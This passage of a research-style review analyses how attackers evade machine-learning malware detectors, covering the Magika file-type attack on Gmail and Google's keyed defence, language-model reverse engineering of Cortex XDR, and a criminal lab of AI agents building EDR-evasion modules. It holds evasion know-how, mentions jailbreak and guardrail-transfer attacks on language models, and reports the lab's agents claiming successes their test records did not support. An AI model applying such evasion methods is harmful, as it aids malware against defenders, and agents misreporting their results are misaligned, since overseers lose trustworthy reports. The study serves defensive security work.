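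The knowledge gained this way covers only what the queries tested, which here was the scanning of files at rest. Yang and colleagues note that a product might still catch an altered program by its behaviour or through analysis in the cloud. An attacker who reads the code can also find things that ordinary scans are unlikely to reveal, however many are run, such as Cylance's list of exceptions, whose names led the researchers to the game.

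A limit on queries would slow this kind of learning considerably and could prevent it. At 66.5 scans per file, the roughly 100,000 malicious files used for training required about 6.7 million scans per product, which took a little over two days at the reported speed. Under a hypothetical limit of 1,000 scans a day, the same work would take 18 years. The limit would offer little protection against an attacker who wants to get a single file through, because they do not need to train a substitute. They can search for that file's critical bytes in about 67 scans, so they could work through about 15 files a day under the same limit.

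Such a limit is also hard to enforce on an installed product, because an attacker can run it offline. At least one criminal group has set up its own laboratory to test against endpoint products. Even in the cloud, the number of scans alone would be a poor sign of an attack, because an ordinary customer may scan many thousands of files in a day. A vendor would do better to look for a long series of nearly identical files from one source, which a search for critical bytes produces.

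Yang and colleagues suggest a similar check, with the product returning random or misleading verdicts once it suspects probing. Customers might then receive a wrong verdict on a real threat. They also propose that vendors keep several independent sets of patterns and choose among them at random for each scan. An attacker could respond by repeating each scan, so this defence would increase the number of queries needed but not make the search impossible. Finally, they suggest updating signatures more often. The results after seven months suggest that the vendors' ordinary updates had not replaced enough patterns to make the attacker start again.

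### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Much evasion research assumes that attackers compute gradients, either on the real model or on a substitute. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues disputed this assumption in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023). According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the team, which came from both industry and academia, could not identify anyone who had used gradients in a real attack.

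Failing to find such an attacker suggests that none exists but doesn't prove it. A vendor that captures an altered file can see what the attacker changed but usually not how they chose the changes, and it may never see the files that successfully evade detection. Still, if the practice were common, people in the industry would probably have come across it.

A good explanation for its absence is that simpler methods are enough. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on systems that look for intrusions in network traffic, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the view that the most practical attacks are simple changes made without knowing or querying the model. The results for antivirus products are consistent with this. Random changes lowered the typical number of detections on VirusTotal from 55 to 43, and in Kozák's tests they worked five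 times as often as a trained attack. Even Skylight Cyber's researchers, who had Cylance's weights and could have calculated gradients, instead appended text from a game.

The argument is stronger for network monitoring than for antivirus software. *A No-Defense Defense* points out that outsiders have no access to the gradients of a deployed network monitor and that such systems are not designed to answer outsiders' queries. In contrast, anyone can buy antivirus software and scan files with it, and buyers can sometimes extract its model.

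*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could try random changes, measure the results and keep the best one. This serves the same purpose as a gradient but takes more trial and error. If so, a test that uses gradients can still reveal a weakness that real attackers could find more slowly, though it may exaggerate how easily they would find it.

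The claim by Apruzzese and colleagues concerns only the use of inside knowledge to calculate gradients. An attacker who never calculates a gradient can still benefit from a leaked score, a list of trusted files or the knowledge that a product reads text strings. If the claim is right, the weights are less useful to real attackers than laboratory results suggest, but we can infer little from it about how useful other inside knowledge is.

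### Why the success rates cannot be subtracted

The gap of about 14 percentage points between the best result against Cylance (88.54%) and MalGuise's best result (74.97%) doesn't show how much inside knowledge helped, because the two attacks targeted different products with different malware and different kinds of changes. They also counted success differently, since the Cylance figure refers to the score from one component and the MalGuise figure to a product's verdict. Comparing Cylance's own estimate of 50% with Yang's 83.78% in the same way would suggest that inside knowledge made attacks less successful.

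The same attack can produce very different success rates in different studies. When Yang and colleagues ran MalGuise, it succeeded 6% of the time against ClamAV, 30% against McAfee and 26% against Kaspersky, compared with 32%, 49% and 11% in the original study. The files and product versions differed, and in the later study MalGuise used verdicts from the substitutes instead of the products. The comparison Yang and colleagues make between their own attack (83.78%) and MalGuise (20.87%) therefore does not isolate the value of knowing the critical bytes. Their attack also encrypted parts of the original program, while MalGuise rearranged its code, so the type of change may account for some of the difference.

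Research on gradient-based attacks has the same problem. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) found that new attacks regularly appear to beat older ones in tests that use different settings and numbers of calls to the model, which can unfairly favour one attack.

A fair comparison would vary only the attacker's knowledge. Every attacker would use the same malicious files, make only the same permitted changes, and face the same version of the product with the same settings. Each would get the same number of queries and the same kind of answer. An evasion would count only if the file still worked and had passed the same set of protective layers.

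Lucas and colleagues came close to this in tests on their own networks. They gave one attacker the weights and another only the score, and allowed both to move code and increase a file's size by up to 5%.

| Network | Files that got through with the weights | Files that got through with only the score |
|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 100% | 95% |
| AvastNet | 99% | 92% |
| Endgame | 100% | 59% |

The comparison slightly favours the attacker with the weights, who had ten tries per file instead of three. The attacker without the weights could query the network after every attempted change, which made the attack about 30 times slower. Knowing the weights gave an advantage of 5 percentage points against one network and 41 against another, so even a fair comparison would not give a single figure that applies to every detector.

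None of the commercial tests described here varied the attacker's knowledge in this way. A researcher could do so with one installed product and three attackers. The first would see only verdicts, the second would also see the scores in the product's log, and the third would also have the feature extractor. Repeating the test with different query limits, such as 10, 100 and 10,000 per file, would be important because an attacker with enough queries can work out some of what the others were given.

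## Gmail's open-source file-type classifier, 2025

Gmail used Magika, a neural network that identifies a file's type, to help decide how to scan attachments. Google has offered the same network as open-source software since February 2024, so anyone could download and study this part of Gmail's malware filter. In 2025, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* showed that changing a few bytes could make Magika misidentify a file, and that this could help malware get through Gmail.

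Milad Nasr led the study, which he and nine co-authors carried out at Google and Google DeepMind. Seven of them had also helped build Magika. The team had Gmail's permission, sent malware only to their own accounts, and helped Google fix the weakness before publishing.

### How Gmail chooses a scanner

Nasr and colleagues describe three stages:

1. A quick scan looks for signatures of known malware.
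2. If it finds nothing, one or more classifiers work out the file's type. Magika is one of these routers, alongside more traditional tools.
3. The file goes to a scanner that specialises in that type, such as PDF documents or Windows programs.

Only Magika was public. Google kept the signatures, the specialised scanners and the rules connecting the stages to itself.

The specialised scanners are too slow to run on everything. *Magika* (2024), Google's release announcement, puts the volume at hundreds of billions of files a week across Gmail, Google Drive and Safe Browsing. Even 100 billion a week would be about 165,000 a second.

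A file's type is hard to determine because a sender can change or remove the extension, and many text formats have no fixed opening bytes. Traditional tools rely on handwritten patterns, which break easily. *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024), the research paper on the network, gives the example of a popular tool that recognises a line of JavaScript only if there are no spaces around the equals sign.

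Magika reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file, whatever the file's size. From these 1,536 bytes, the first version calculated a probability for each of 113 file types. If no type reaches its own threshold, Magika returns a general label such as "unknown". It achieved an average F1 score of 99% on a test set of 1.2 million files.

This accuracy improved Gmail's security. Google says Magika let it examine 11% more files with its specialised document scanners than its earlier handwritten rules did. Fratantonio and colleagues estimate that several million files a day reached the scanners for Microsoft Office documents only because of Magika.

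Magika's developers trained and tested it mainly on harmless files. They excluded any VirusTotal file that an antivirus engine had flagged, because malware is more likely to disguise its type and would have made the labels less reliable. This was a sensible way to get clean training data, but it left few examples of the files that a malware filter most needs to route correctly.

### Why it is enough to fool the router

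Magika identifies a file's type but does not judge whether the file is harmful. But if it labels a malicious PDF as a Windows program, the file goes to a scanner that looks for suspicious program code and finds none. The PDF scanner might have recognised the malware immediately, but it never receives the file, so the attacker does not need to know how that scanner works.

Kaspersky had argued that fooling one model is not enough to get malware past a product with many layers. A model that routes files is an exception, because it determines which later layers examine each file.

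Attackers could exploit this before scanners used neural networks for routing. In *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit* (2012), Jana and Shmatikov reported 45 ways to get simple, well-known viruses past antivirus scanners without changing the viruses' code. Some made a file look like another type to the scanner but still open correctly on the recipient's computer. Others exploited differences in how the scanner and the computer read the same format. All 36 scanners they tested were vulnerable to both kinds of attack. Three of the techniques also got past Gmail's scanner, although Jana and Shmatikov did not know which scanner Gmail used.

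Magika replaced handwritten patterns with a model that would still classify a file correctly if someone added a few spaces. But Fratantonio and colleagues warned that attackers might use the public model to calculate small changes to a file that would cause it to be misclassified. They thought it might be difficult to automate this while keeping the file usable.

### White-box against the model, gray-box against Gmail

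Nasr and colleagues call their attack white-box because the attacker has Magika's complete design and weights. But the attack is gray-box against Gmail as a whole, because the attacker does not have the signatures, the other routers or the specialised scanners.

The published weights are most useful to an attacker if Gmail runs the same ones. The researchers state that it did when they reported the attack to Google, and as Google employees they were in a position to know. They had initially assumed the weights were the same, then sent several files through Gmail and found that it behaved much like the public version. An outsider could run the same test with two email accounts, but a few matching results cannot prove that two networks are identical, and the researchers do not say exactly what they compared.

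Attackers had to extract the model behind Chrome's phishing filter from the browser. They could skip that step with Magika because its model was public and documented.

### The search for the right bytes

The researchers adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method that Nasr, his co-author Nicholas Carlini and others had developed to find text that makes a language model ignore its safety training. It changes the input one piece at a time:

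1. The attacker uses the gradient to estimate which bytes have the most influence on Magika's answer.
2. They try many different values for those bytes on their own copy of Magika.
3. They keep the change that most reduces Magika's confidence in the correct type, and start again from the altered file.

In a hypothetical example, Magika gives a file a 97% probability of being a PDF. The best single change lowers this to 80%, a second lowers it to 45%, and a third lowers it to 15%. By then, another type has a higher probability, so Magika returns that type instead.

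The second step needs trials because the gradient describes the effect of a very small change, while a byte can change only by whole numbers. The attack on Kaspersky had a similar problem with the bits of a Bloom filter. Results improved with more trials per step up to about 8,000, then levelled off.

The gradient saves time, but an attacker with a private copy of Magika could attack it without one. There are about 392,000 ways (1,536 × 255) to change a single byte of Magika's input. Fratantonio and colleagues measured a speed of just under 6 milliseconds per file on one processor. At that speed, trying every change would take about 38 minutes, compared with 47 seconds for 8,000 trials guided by the gradient. Thirteen such steps would take about eight hours instead of ten minutes. Nasr and colleagues present Magika as a case where computing gradients would be worthwhile for a real attacker,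 a situation that Apruzzese and colleagues had found to be rare. These figures suggest that having the model offline matters more than having its gradient.

### Results against Magika

The researchers first allowed the attacker to change any byte, even if this broke the file. They used 1,130 files, ten for each of the 113 types. They then repeated the attack on seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word documents, and permitted only changes that kept the file working.

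| Permitted changes | File types | Bytes changed | Success rate against Magika |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 113 | 5 | 90% |
| Only those that keep the file working | 7 | 13 | 90% |

With more changes, the attack succeeded on every file in both tests. Office documents needed the most.

Keeping a file usable was easier than Fratantonio and colleagues had expected. The recipient's computer has to recognise the format, and the program that opens the file has to read it. But most formats contain comments, descriptions or other data that don't affect what the file does. According to Nasr and colleagues, most common binary formats have room for over 1,000 such bytes near the beginning of the file, or an attacker can make room.

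Magika reads so little of a file that thirteen bytes make up almost 1% of its input, even when the file is several megabytes long. The attacker can ignore the rest of the file, which is why the attack needs so few changes compared with the 60 kilobytes of text that the researchers had appended to malware to fool Cylance's product.

The 90% is the share of files that Magika misidentified, not the share that would have got through Gmail. The test files came from Magika's own test set, so most were presumably harmless, though this should matter little for a model that only identifies file types. The figure for 13 bytes may also come from a sample of only 70 files, ten for each of seven formats. The researchers checked that the malware in their Gmail demonstration still worked after the changes, but they did not check this thoroughly for every format.

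### One PDF through Gmail

To show that the weakness affected the whole filter, the researchers got a malicious PDF through Gmail. This was a proof of concept with a single file, so it provides no success rate. It also depended on several conditions:

- **Signatures:** They chose a PDF from VirusTotal that popular antivirus scanners did not detect, so that the first stage would not stop it.
- **Other routers:** They altered the file to fool traditional file-type tools as well as Magika.
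- **File extension:** They removed the ending ".pdf", because Gmail appeared to send any file with that ending to the PDF scanner, whatever Magika's answer. Gmail refused files ending in ".exe" outright.
- **Recipient:** The altered PDF opened correctly on a version of the Linux system Ubuntu, which can recognise a PDF without its extension. On other systems, the attacker might have to persuade the recipient to add the extension.

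Gmail delivered the message to a second account that the researchers controlled. They conclude that the file had reached the wrong scanner. That is the most likely explanation, but they do not report a result for the same PDF with its extension removed and its bytes unchanged. Without this comparison, it is unclear how much the changes aimed at Magika contributed.

The need to remove the file extension probably limits the attack most. An attachment with no extension looks odd and may not open, but if the attacker keeps the extension, the file has to get past the PDF scanner. The demonstration shows that a weakness in the router could affect the whole system, but not that an ordinary malware campaign could have relied on it.

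### Defences that more substitutes overcame

Google could not withdraw the published weights, but it could use a different model in Gmail. An attacker would then have to develop the altered files on a substitute model and hope that they also fooled Gmail's. The researchers tested several ways to make the private model differ from the public one. They assumed that the attacker knew the public model's design and training method, could collect similar training files, and knew which defence Google had chosen.

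| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Train the same design again from different random starting weights | 35% of attacks transferred with 10 changed bytes, but additional substitutes brought the rate close to that of a direct attack |
| Use a different network design | Fewer attacks transferred, but substitutes with a variety of designs raised the rate |
| Read different parts of each file | Far fewer attacks transferred at first, but with up to 4,096 substitutes the success rate rose above 90% |
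| Train on altered files | The model resisted changes up to the size used in training, but its accuracy fell from 99% to 97% for 10 bytes and below 90% for 15 |
| Adjust the public model so that its gradient differs from the private one's | Fewer attacks transferred, but substitutes adjusted in the same way restored much of the success |

The first row is also one of the few direct measurements of how much an attacker gains from knowing a production model's weights. The files, search method and number of changed bytes were the same, so only access to the real weights differed. An attacker who changed ten bytes succeeded at least 90% of the time with the weights and 35% of the time with one substitute model. Most of this advantage disappeared when the attacker trained more substitutes, so the weights mainly saved computing time. The attacker with substitutes still knew Magika's design and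 how Google had trained it, so the experiment does not show how someone without that information would have done.

Additional substitute models help because a change that fools only one may exploit a quirk that Gmail's model does not share, while a change that fools dozens more likely exploits something common to all models trained for this task. Attacks can also transfer to the commercial filters that protect language models. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (2025) reports that attackers can evade a filter they cannot inspect by using models they have full access to, although the only commercial filter it tested was Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield.

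Hiding which parts of the file the model reads failed for another reason. The number of sensible choices is limited, and an attacker can narrow them down by sending test files with shifted contents and observing which files change the result.

### A secret key in front of the network

The defence that Google adopted gives the attacker far more possibilities to consider. The program scrambles a file's 1,536 bytes with a secret key before passing them to the private network. The researchers train the network on scrambled files, so it learns to recognise file types in that form.

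For the scrambling, the researchers used part of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used encryption method. AES divides data into blocks of 16 bytes, which makes 96 blocks for each file, then replaces, rearranges and mixes the bytes in each block over several rounds. The researchers used only one round because full encryption makes data look random to anyone without the key, and a network could learn nothing useful from it.

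In a standard AES round, changing one byte of a block affects four bytes of the result, and after a second round it affects all 16. This probably explains why the network's accuracy fell significantly as the researchers added rounds. They also scrambled each block separately, so identical blocks produced identical results. If many PDFs begin with the same 16 bytes, for example, the network can learn the scrambled version of that block. Accuracy fell much more when the researchers used a method that made each block depend on the previous one.

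The key makes transfer difficult because it changes how bytes are scrambled for the network. Suppose an attacker finds a change that makes a substitute with one key classify a PDF as a ZIP archive. With another key, the same change produces a different scrambled block, which may not resemble a ZIP archive. A standard AES key has at least 128 bits, or about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities, so the attacker can train substitutes for only a tiny fraction of them.

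One round of AES would be poor protection for a confidential message, but a sender of Gmail attachments never sees the scrambled bytes, whereas someone trying to break encryption usually has the encrypted text.

### What the defence achieved

The researchers tested the defence against an attacker with 512 substitute models, each with its own key. According to the study's abstract, this attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed just 20% of the time. Fratantonio and colleagues report that training the original Magika took almost seven days on a computer with one graphics card. At that speed, training 512 substitutes on one such machine would take nearly ten years, although an attacker could rent many machines or train the substitutes less thoroughly.

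The drop in attack success from 90% with 13 bytes to 20% with 50 bytes is partly due to keeping the model private, because the first attacker had the real weights and the second relied on transfer. The results for the other defences are a better comparison. With enough substitute models, the attacker overcame a private model that read different parts of the file, but the keyed model still resisted an attack using 512 substitutes.

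Some of the remaining 20% may not be due to transfer. Nasr and colleagues found that Magika can also misidentify a file after many random changes, and they suspect that ordinary classification errors partly explain the successes they saw with many changed bytes.

The number of changed bytes is also a weak measure of how hard the attack is. Counting changes makes sense for images, because a person would notice if too many pixels changed. But nobody looks at the unused bytes in a malicious file, so an attacker with room for 1,000 changes has no reason to stop at 50. The researchers acknowledge this and use the number mainly to compare defences.

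The researchers report that one round adds less than a microsecond per file, which is negligible next to Magika's roughly six milliseconds. They also write that one round does not greatly affect accuracy, but they show the loss only in a graph. An exact figure would be useful at Gmail's scale. If accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points (a hypothetical figure), Magika would misidentify another 100 million of every 100 billion files. The researchers rejected training on altered files partly because even a small loss of accuracy would affect millions of users.

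Google has deployed the keyed model in Gmail, and Nasr and colleagues state that their attacks no longer work there. The defence does not protect against someone who obtains the key and the private weights, or who sends Gmail enough test files to find a change that fools the classifier. If the key leaked, Google could choose a new one, but it would have to retrain the network, which recognises only files scrambled with the key it was trained on.

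This solution suits a filter that runs entirely on the vendor's servers. It would not have protected Chrome's phishing filter, because every copy of the browser would have contained the key.

### The case for publishing the model

Google released Magika to help other developers identify files more accurately and to give researchers a reliable tool. Nasr and colleagues add that although publication may make attacks easier, it also lets researchers study a system in real use and develop better defences. They compare their solution to encryption, where the method can be public as long as the key stays secret.

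The 2012 attacks support part of this argument. Jana and Shmatikov had found dozens of weaknesses in scanners whose code they had never seen, so they called the secrecy of file-processing code "a weak defense". Keeping Magika private would therefore not have made Gmail's routing safe.

But the Gmail study is weak evidence that publication led anyone to find the problem. Most of the researchers had helped build Magika and all of them worked for the company that owned it, so they could have run the same tests on an unpublished model. The evidence would be stronger if outside researchers had found and reported the weakness. Publication did make it possible for outsiders to find it, and it lets them check the results now, even though Nasr and colleagues have kept their attack code private.

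The researchers also claim that, with a defence like theirs, access to the public version gives an attacker "no advantage". Their results support only the narrower claim that files altered to fool substitute models rarely fool the keyed model. They did not compare attackers who knew Magika's design with attackers who had never seen it. Knowing the design could help, because the public code shows that Magika reads only three short parts of a file. If Gmail's private version reads the same parts, an attacker can concentrate even random changes there.

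The risk is greater for other organisations that use Magika. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) reports that the software has over a million downloads a month and recognises more than 200 file types. Google's project page, *Magika*, lists VirusTotal and abuse.ch, which collects information about malware, among the services that have integrated the software. Any organisation that uses the public weights to route suspicious files is in the position Gmail was in before the fix, except that newer versions have a slightly different design.

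Such an organisation could train its own keyed version, because Google has published the code for the defence. But it would have to find suitable training data, because Google has not released its own. Nasr and colleagues collected 20 million files for their substitutes from VirusTotal and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A large security company could do the same, but a small one would probably use the public model as it is.

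On balance, publishing Magika seems defensible, since the software has many uses unrelated to security. Google's avoidable mistake was running the published weights unchanged in a filter that attackers had a strong reason to defeat. Training a separate model for Gmail from the beginning would alone have cut the success rate of a ten-byte attack with one substitute from at least 90% to 35%.

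## Reverse engineering endpoint products with language models, 2026

Google published its Magika model, but most vendors keep theirs private, so an attacker who wants to know how an endpoint product works has to reverse engineer a copy. Skylight Cyber's researchers did this by hand to Cylance's antivirus. In 2026, two companies that test their clients' defences by attacking them reported that large language models now do much of this work. Their reports are good evidence that learning a product's internals now takes less effort, but they contain much less evidence on whether evasion succeeds more often.

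### From weeks to days

A shipped program has lost most of the names and comments its developers used, so reverse engineers have to work out what thousands of functions do from the machine code. According to Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*, analysts at the research group SentinelLABS found early language models too crude for real work until September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Cisco Talos' *Using LLM as a reverse engineering sidekick* still presented language models as a way to "complement, rather than replace" malware analysts' work.

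*The Defensive Stack is Exposed* (Elze, 2026) reports that work that used to take skilled reverse engineers weeks took days with a language model. Elze's company, TrustedSec, analysed five commercial endpoint products, which he does not name. The model mapped each product, summarised its parts and compared versions, while a person checked the results and made the decisions. The same approach worked on every vendor's product with minor adjustments, which Elze attributes to similar designs and similar commercial pressures.

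He gives no hours, so the saving is hard to quantify. It could be about fivefold (from three weeks to four days) or less than threefold (from two weeks to five days). The Cylance analysis had taken only about a week, including the bypass and the write-up, so a simple product never took very long to understand. The saving should be greater for current products, which can contain thousands of rules and several models. Saving an expert's time also matters, because an expert who only has to check results can study several products at once, or study one again after each update.

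Vendors can't do much to stop attackers from getting a copy of their products. Some refuse to sell to researchers or require a minimum number of licences, but Elze notes that copies turn up in customer trials, on university download sites and among files submitted to VirusTotal. He thinks such restrictions mainly hinder independent researchers.

### What came out of Cortex XDR

*Accelerating EDR Evasion with LLM-Driven Analysis* (Chester, 2026) supplies the technical detail that Elze leaves out. Chester, who works for SpecterOps, analyzed Cortex XDR, Palo Alto Networks' endpoint product. He used two OpenAI models intended for security work, GPT-5.4-Cyber and later GPT-5.5-Cyber, and gave them a copy of the program and data from a computer that had been running it. The models worked only on these local files, so Palo Alto Networks would have had little chance of noticing.

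The language models recovered a large part of what the product uses to make decisions on the customer's computer:

- **File rules:** thousands of patterns for recognising known malware, with an inventory of 6,358 entries.
- **Behavioural rules:** 9,350 rules about what programs do while they run. Settings on this computer switched off 494 of them, which left 8,856 active.
- **Machine learning models:** seven detectors for different kinds of file, each with a small program that runs it offline.

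Palo Alto Networks had encrypted some of the rules, but the language models found what they needed to decrypt them in the product's files, as Skylight Cyber's researchers had with Cylance's model. Other information about the rules was in plain text.

An attacker who can read a detection rule knows what to avoid, because the rule either matches or it doesn't. A model weighs thousands of features together, so reading it doesn't directly reveal which changes to a file would be enough to evade detection.

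### How the trees produce a score

Cylance's model had been a neural network, but the ones in Cortex XDR are tree ensembles. Each decision tree asks a series of questions about a file's features, and the answers lead to an end point, or leaf, that holds a number. The detector adds up the numbers from all the trees and converts the sum s into a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, as Chrome's phishing filter did:

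score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

PDFrate's decision trees each cast one vote, whereas a leaf in Cortex XDR can count for a lot or a little.

Solving the formula for s shows how large the sum has to be for a given threshold τ:

s = ln(τ / (1 − τ))

For τ = 0.88 this is ln(0.88 / 0.12), or about 1.99. Chester published the feature count and the threshold for four of the seven models, and the last column follows from the formula.

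| Type of file | Features | Threshold | Sum needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows programs | 22,977 | 0.88 | 1.99 |
| PowerShell scripts | 26,142 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| VBS scripts | 707 | 0.27 | −0.99 |
| JavaScript | 9,355 | 0.75 | 1.10 |

A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5. The VBS detector can therefore flag a script whose leaves add up to a negative number, while a program needs a clearly positive sum to be flagged. This does not necessarily make the VBS detector stricter, because harmless VBS scripts may typically score far lower than harmless programs.

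Suppose a detector has only three trees, far fewer than a real ensemble, and a malicious program reaches leaves worth 1.4, 0.9 and −0.2. The sum is 2.1 and the score is 0.89, so the detector flags the program. If the attacker changes a feature so that the second tree leads to a leaf worth 0.5 instead of 0.9, the sum falls to 1.7 and the score to 0.85, and the program passes. In a real ensemble, the same feature may appear in many trees, and a change that leads to a lower-valued leaf in one tree can lead to a higher-valued leaf in another.

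An attacker can't use gradients here because the score, like that of PDFrate's trees, doesn't change smoothly. But someone with an offline copy can try changes and read the score after each one, and the calculations for Magika suggested that this kind of access is more useful than the gradient.

In Li and colleagues' scheme, this attacker knows all the features (a₃ = 1) and the complete model (a₄ = 1) and can query it without limit (a₅ = 1), but has none of the training data (a₁ = 0). Skylight Cyber's researchers had been in much the same position.

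### What Chester tested

Language models sometimes produce convincing but false results, so Chester checked some of the findings on the real product. He added text from one of the recovered file rules to a harmless program, and Cortex XDR raised the alert he expected. He also ran a command that matched a behavioural rule, and this raised the expected alert too.

A third test comes closest to measuring how much knowing the rules helped. One recovered rule covers a way of stealing password data and contains an exception for a particular legitimate use. The product detected the ordinary command when Chester ran it, but there was no local detection when he ran a version that fell under the exception. The action and the product were the same in both runs, so the difference came from knowing the rule, although this is only one example.

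These tests covered only a few of the more than 15,000 entries. Even so, the rest of the extracted text is probably genuine, because a wrong decryption normally produces gibberish, not thousands of readable rules. The language model's explanations of how the rules work together are more likely to contain errors.

There is less evidence on the seven detectors. Chester ran the one for Windows programs on two files and got clearly different scores, which shows that the offline copy works. It probably gives the same scores as the product, since it uses the product's own component to extract features. But Chester did not report altering a file to lower its score, so there is no evasion rate to compare with the 88.54% for Cylance. The language model's report includes advice to attackers on which kinds of change should work best, but he did not report testing it.

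Chester also built a prototype in which language models imitate a Windows computer and the product's response to commands. It correctly predicted that the product would detect the password command, and it suggested a way around the rule. He already knew the answer in this case and says the prototype needs more work. An attacker would not need a simulation for the seven detectors, because the attacker can run them directly.

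Chester writes that SpecterOps has put every major vendor's product through the same process and keeps the extracted rules and models on an internal server, but he shows results only for Cortex XDR. The claim is plausible, since Elze of TrustedSec reports similar experience with five products. However, the two accounts are not entirely independent. Chester wrote his partly in response to Elze's, and both companies sell simulated attacks, so they benefit if customers doubt the endpoint products they use.

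The tests also left out cloud analysis. Endpoint products send records of activity to the vendor, which can raise an alert even if the software on the computer did nothing. Chester acknowledges that local detection provides only a fraction of such a product's benefit, and @IT's *LLMでEDRを“丸裸”に AIで防御ロジックを解析する時代が始まる* (2026), a Japanese news report on his work, repeats this. Chester's password command may have avoided every local rule and still have looked suspicious on Palo Alto Networks' servers.

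### Palo Alto Networks' response

Palo Alto Networks does not appear to have replied publicly to Chester's findings. Before his post, it had dealt with two cases in which outsiders read its rules.

In the first, Shmuel Cohen of the security company SafeBreach found rule files that Cortex XDR stored in plain text, and edited them so that the product no longer stopped his attack. Dark Reading's *Evil XDR* (2024) reports that Palo Alto Networks fixed every weakness he used except the lack of encryption. Cohen and the company agreed that encryption would add only one step for an attacker, who could read the files once the product decrypted them. Palo Alto Networks' *PAN-SA-2024-0005* (2024) says that a content update detects and prevents Cohen's technique, and that the company knew of no malicious use of it.

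In the second case, researchers at InfoGuard Labs decrypted behavioural rules that the company did encrypt. Cyber Security News' *Researchers Decrypt and Exploit Encrypted Palo Alto Cortex XDR BIOC Rules* reports that they found exceptions so broad that an attacker could use them to avoid behavioural detection altogether. According to VPN Central's *Researchers decrypt Palo Alto Cortex XDR BIOC rules*, the company removed the broad exceptions in version 9.1 and changed how the product generates its keys. The researchers warned that attackers who studied the rules might still find narrower exceptions.

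Chester's results fit that warning. One of the rule files his language model decrypted is labeled 9.1.0, so it seems to date from after the change. Version 9.1 came out on 25 January 2026 and Chester published on 29 June, so the new encryption seems to have been broken within about five months. The exception he used was narrow. Removing the broad exceptions was still worthwhile, because an attacker now has to find a suitable exception for each action.

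Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, collected 405 samples of malware that involved AI in some way, only 12 of which had appeared on computers protected by Cortex XDR. It says the company's products blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer. But an attacker who uses a language model to study a product and then adjusts ordinary malware by hand leaves no AI in the malware. A count of this kind would probably miss that attacker, particularly if the evasion worked.

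### A criminal test laboratory

Criminals are also using language models against endpoint products, although the best-documented group did not reverse engineer the software. Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes a lab where an attacker tested malware against Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft products. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) adds that the same attacker later deployed ransomware and stole data.

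About a dozen AI agents (language models that use other software to carry out tasks) worked in the attacker's laboratory. One, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, set rules for the rest. Others tested malware, wrote documentation or set up computers. The agents also read articles by security researchers, including SpecterOps' blog, which was intended to help defenders, and turned the techniques in them into experiments. People reviewed the results between rounds.

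One test computer had no endpoint product. This was a sensible control, because malware that fails on an unprotected computer is broken, but if it fails only on a protected one, the product has probably stopped it.

The agents produced nearly 80 modules that tried more than 70 evasion techniques. They reported many failures at first, but after several rounds claimed that almost every module worked. Sophos found that the recorded test results did not necessarily support this claim. Its director of threat intelligence, Rafe Pilling, said in Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) that the company could not fully explain the gap. He said that hallucination, a language model's tendency to make things up, had likely played a part.

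Sophos's doubt that its product failed is reasonable, though the company has an interest in doubting it and published no success rates of its own. When the same system writes the malware, runs the test and reports the outcome, it may record success where a person would see that the program had crashed before doing anything. Chester's checks on the real product guard against this kind of mistake.

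The attack was closer to black-box than gray-box, because the attacker learned from how live products reacted and from published research. It was also easier to detect than Chester's analysis. Sophos discovered the laboratory when an unusual device registered under a customer's account and triggered alerts. An attacker who runs a recovered detector on a disconnected computer avoids this risk of discovery, though the detector covers only part of the product.

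Sophos says the agents cut weeks of work to days, the same saving Elze reports for reverse engineering. It also says it could examine this operation only because the attacker left the tools on a device it could access, and that AI assistance usually does not show up in the data vendors collect. Such laboratories may therefore be more common than a single documented case suggests.

### Whether vendors can keep up

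Elze raises an obvious objection to his own argument: vendors can use the same language models. They also have the source code, data from customers' computers and equipment for testing. Palo Alto Networks wrote in *A New Era of Security* (2026) that it had had "early, unbounded access" to the latest AI models for several months. In *Fighting AI with AI*, the company says it studied simulated attacks by an AI system from Tenzai and used the results to add detection models to Cortex XDR, but it gives no independent measurement of the improvement.

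According to Elze, the hard part for a vendor is delivering a fix. An attacker can use a weakness within days of finding it, but a vendor needs weeks or months to confirm the problem, make sure the fix breaks nothing else, try it with a few customers and release it in stages. InfoGuard's case was slow even by this standard. Cyber Security News dates the report to Palo Alto Networks to July 2025 and the fix to the end of February 2026.

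The delay exists partly because a faulty update could block legitimate programs on every customer's computers at once, but vendors can avoid much of it for some kinds of protection. Help Net Security's *Elastic Defend now covers 800+ vulnerable drivers* (2026) describes how the security company Elastic handles vulnerable drivers. Drivers are programs with deep access to Windows, and attackers install a legitimate one with a known flaw and use it to disable the security software. Elastic monitors three public sources for such drivers, generates a rule for each new one and sends it to customers without waiting for a new version of the product. Its set of rules grew from 65 in 2023 to more than 800.

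Each of these rules identifies a particular driver, so false alarms are unlikely and automation is relatively safe. Changing a machine learning model is riskier because the change can affect the verdict on any file.

When attackers can analyze a product faster, its vendor must update it more often to limit how long they can use what they learn. As an invented example, suppose a vendor replaces its local rules and models every 30 days, and an attacker needs 21 days to understand each version. The attacker can then use that knowledge for 9 days. If the analysis takes only 3 days, the attacker has 27 days, and the vendor would need to replace everything every 12 days to reduce this to 9 again. In reality the vendor's position is worse, because most updates leave much of the product unchanged and language models are good at comparing versions. Elze points out that an update can also show attackers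 which weakness the vendor has just fixed, which they can then exploit against customers who have not yet installed the update.

### Encryption and obfuscation

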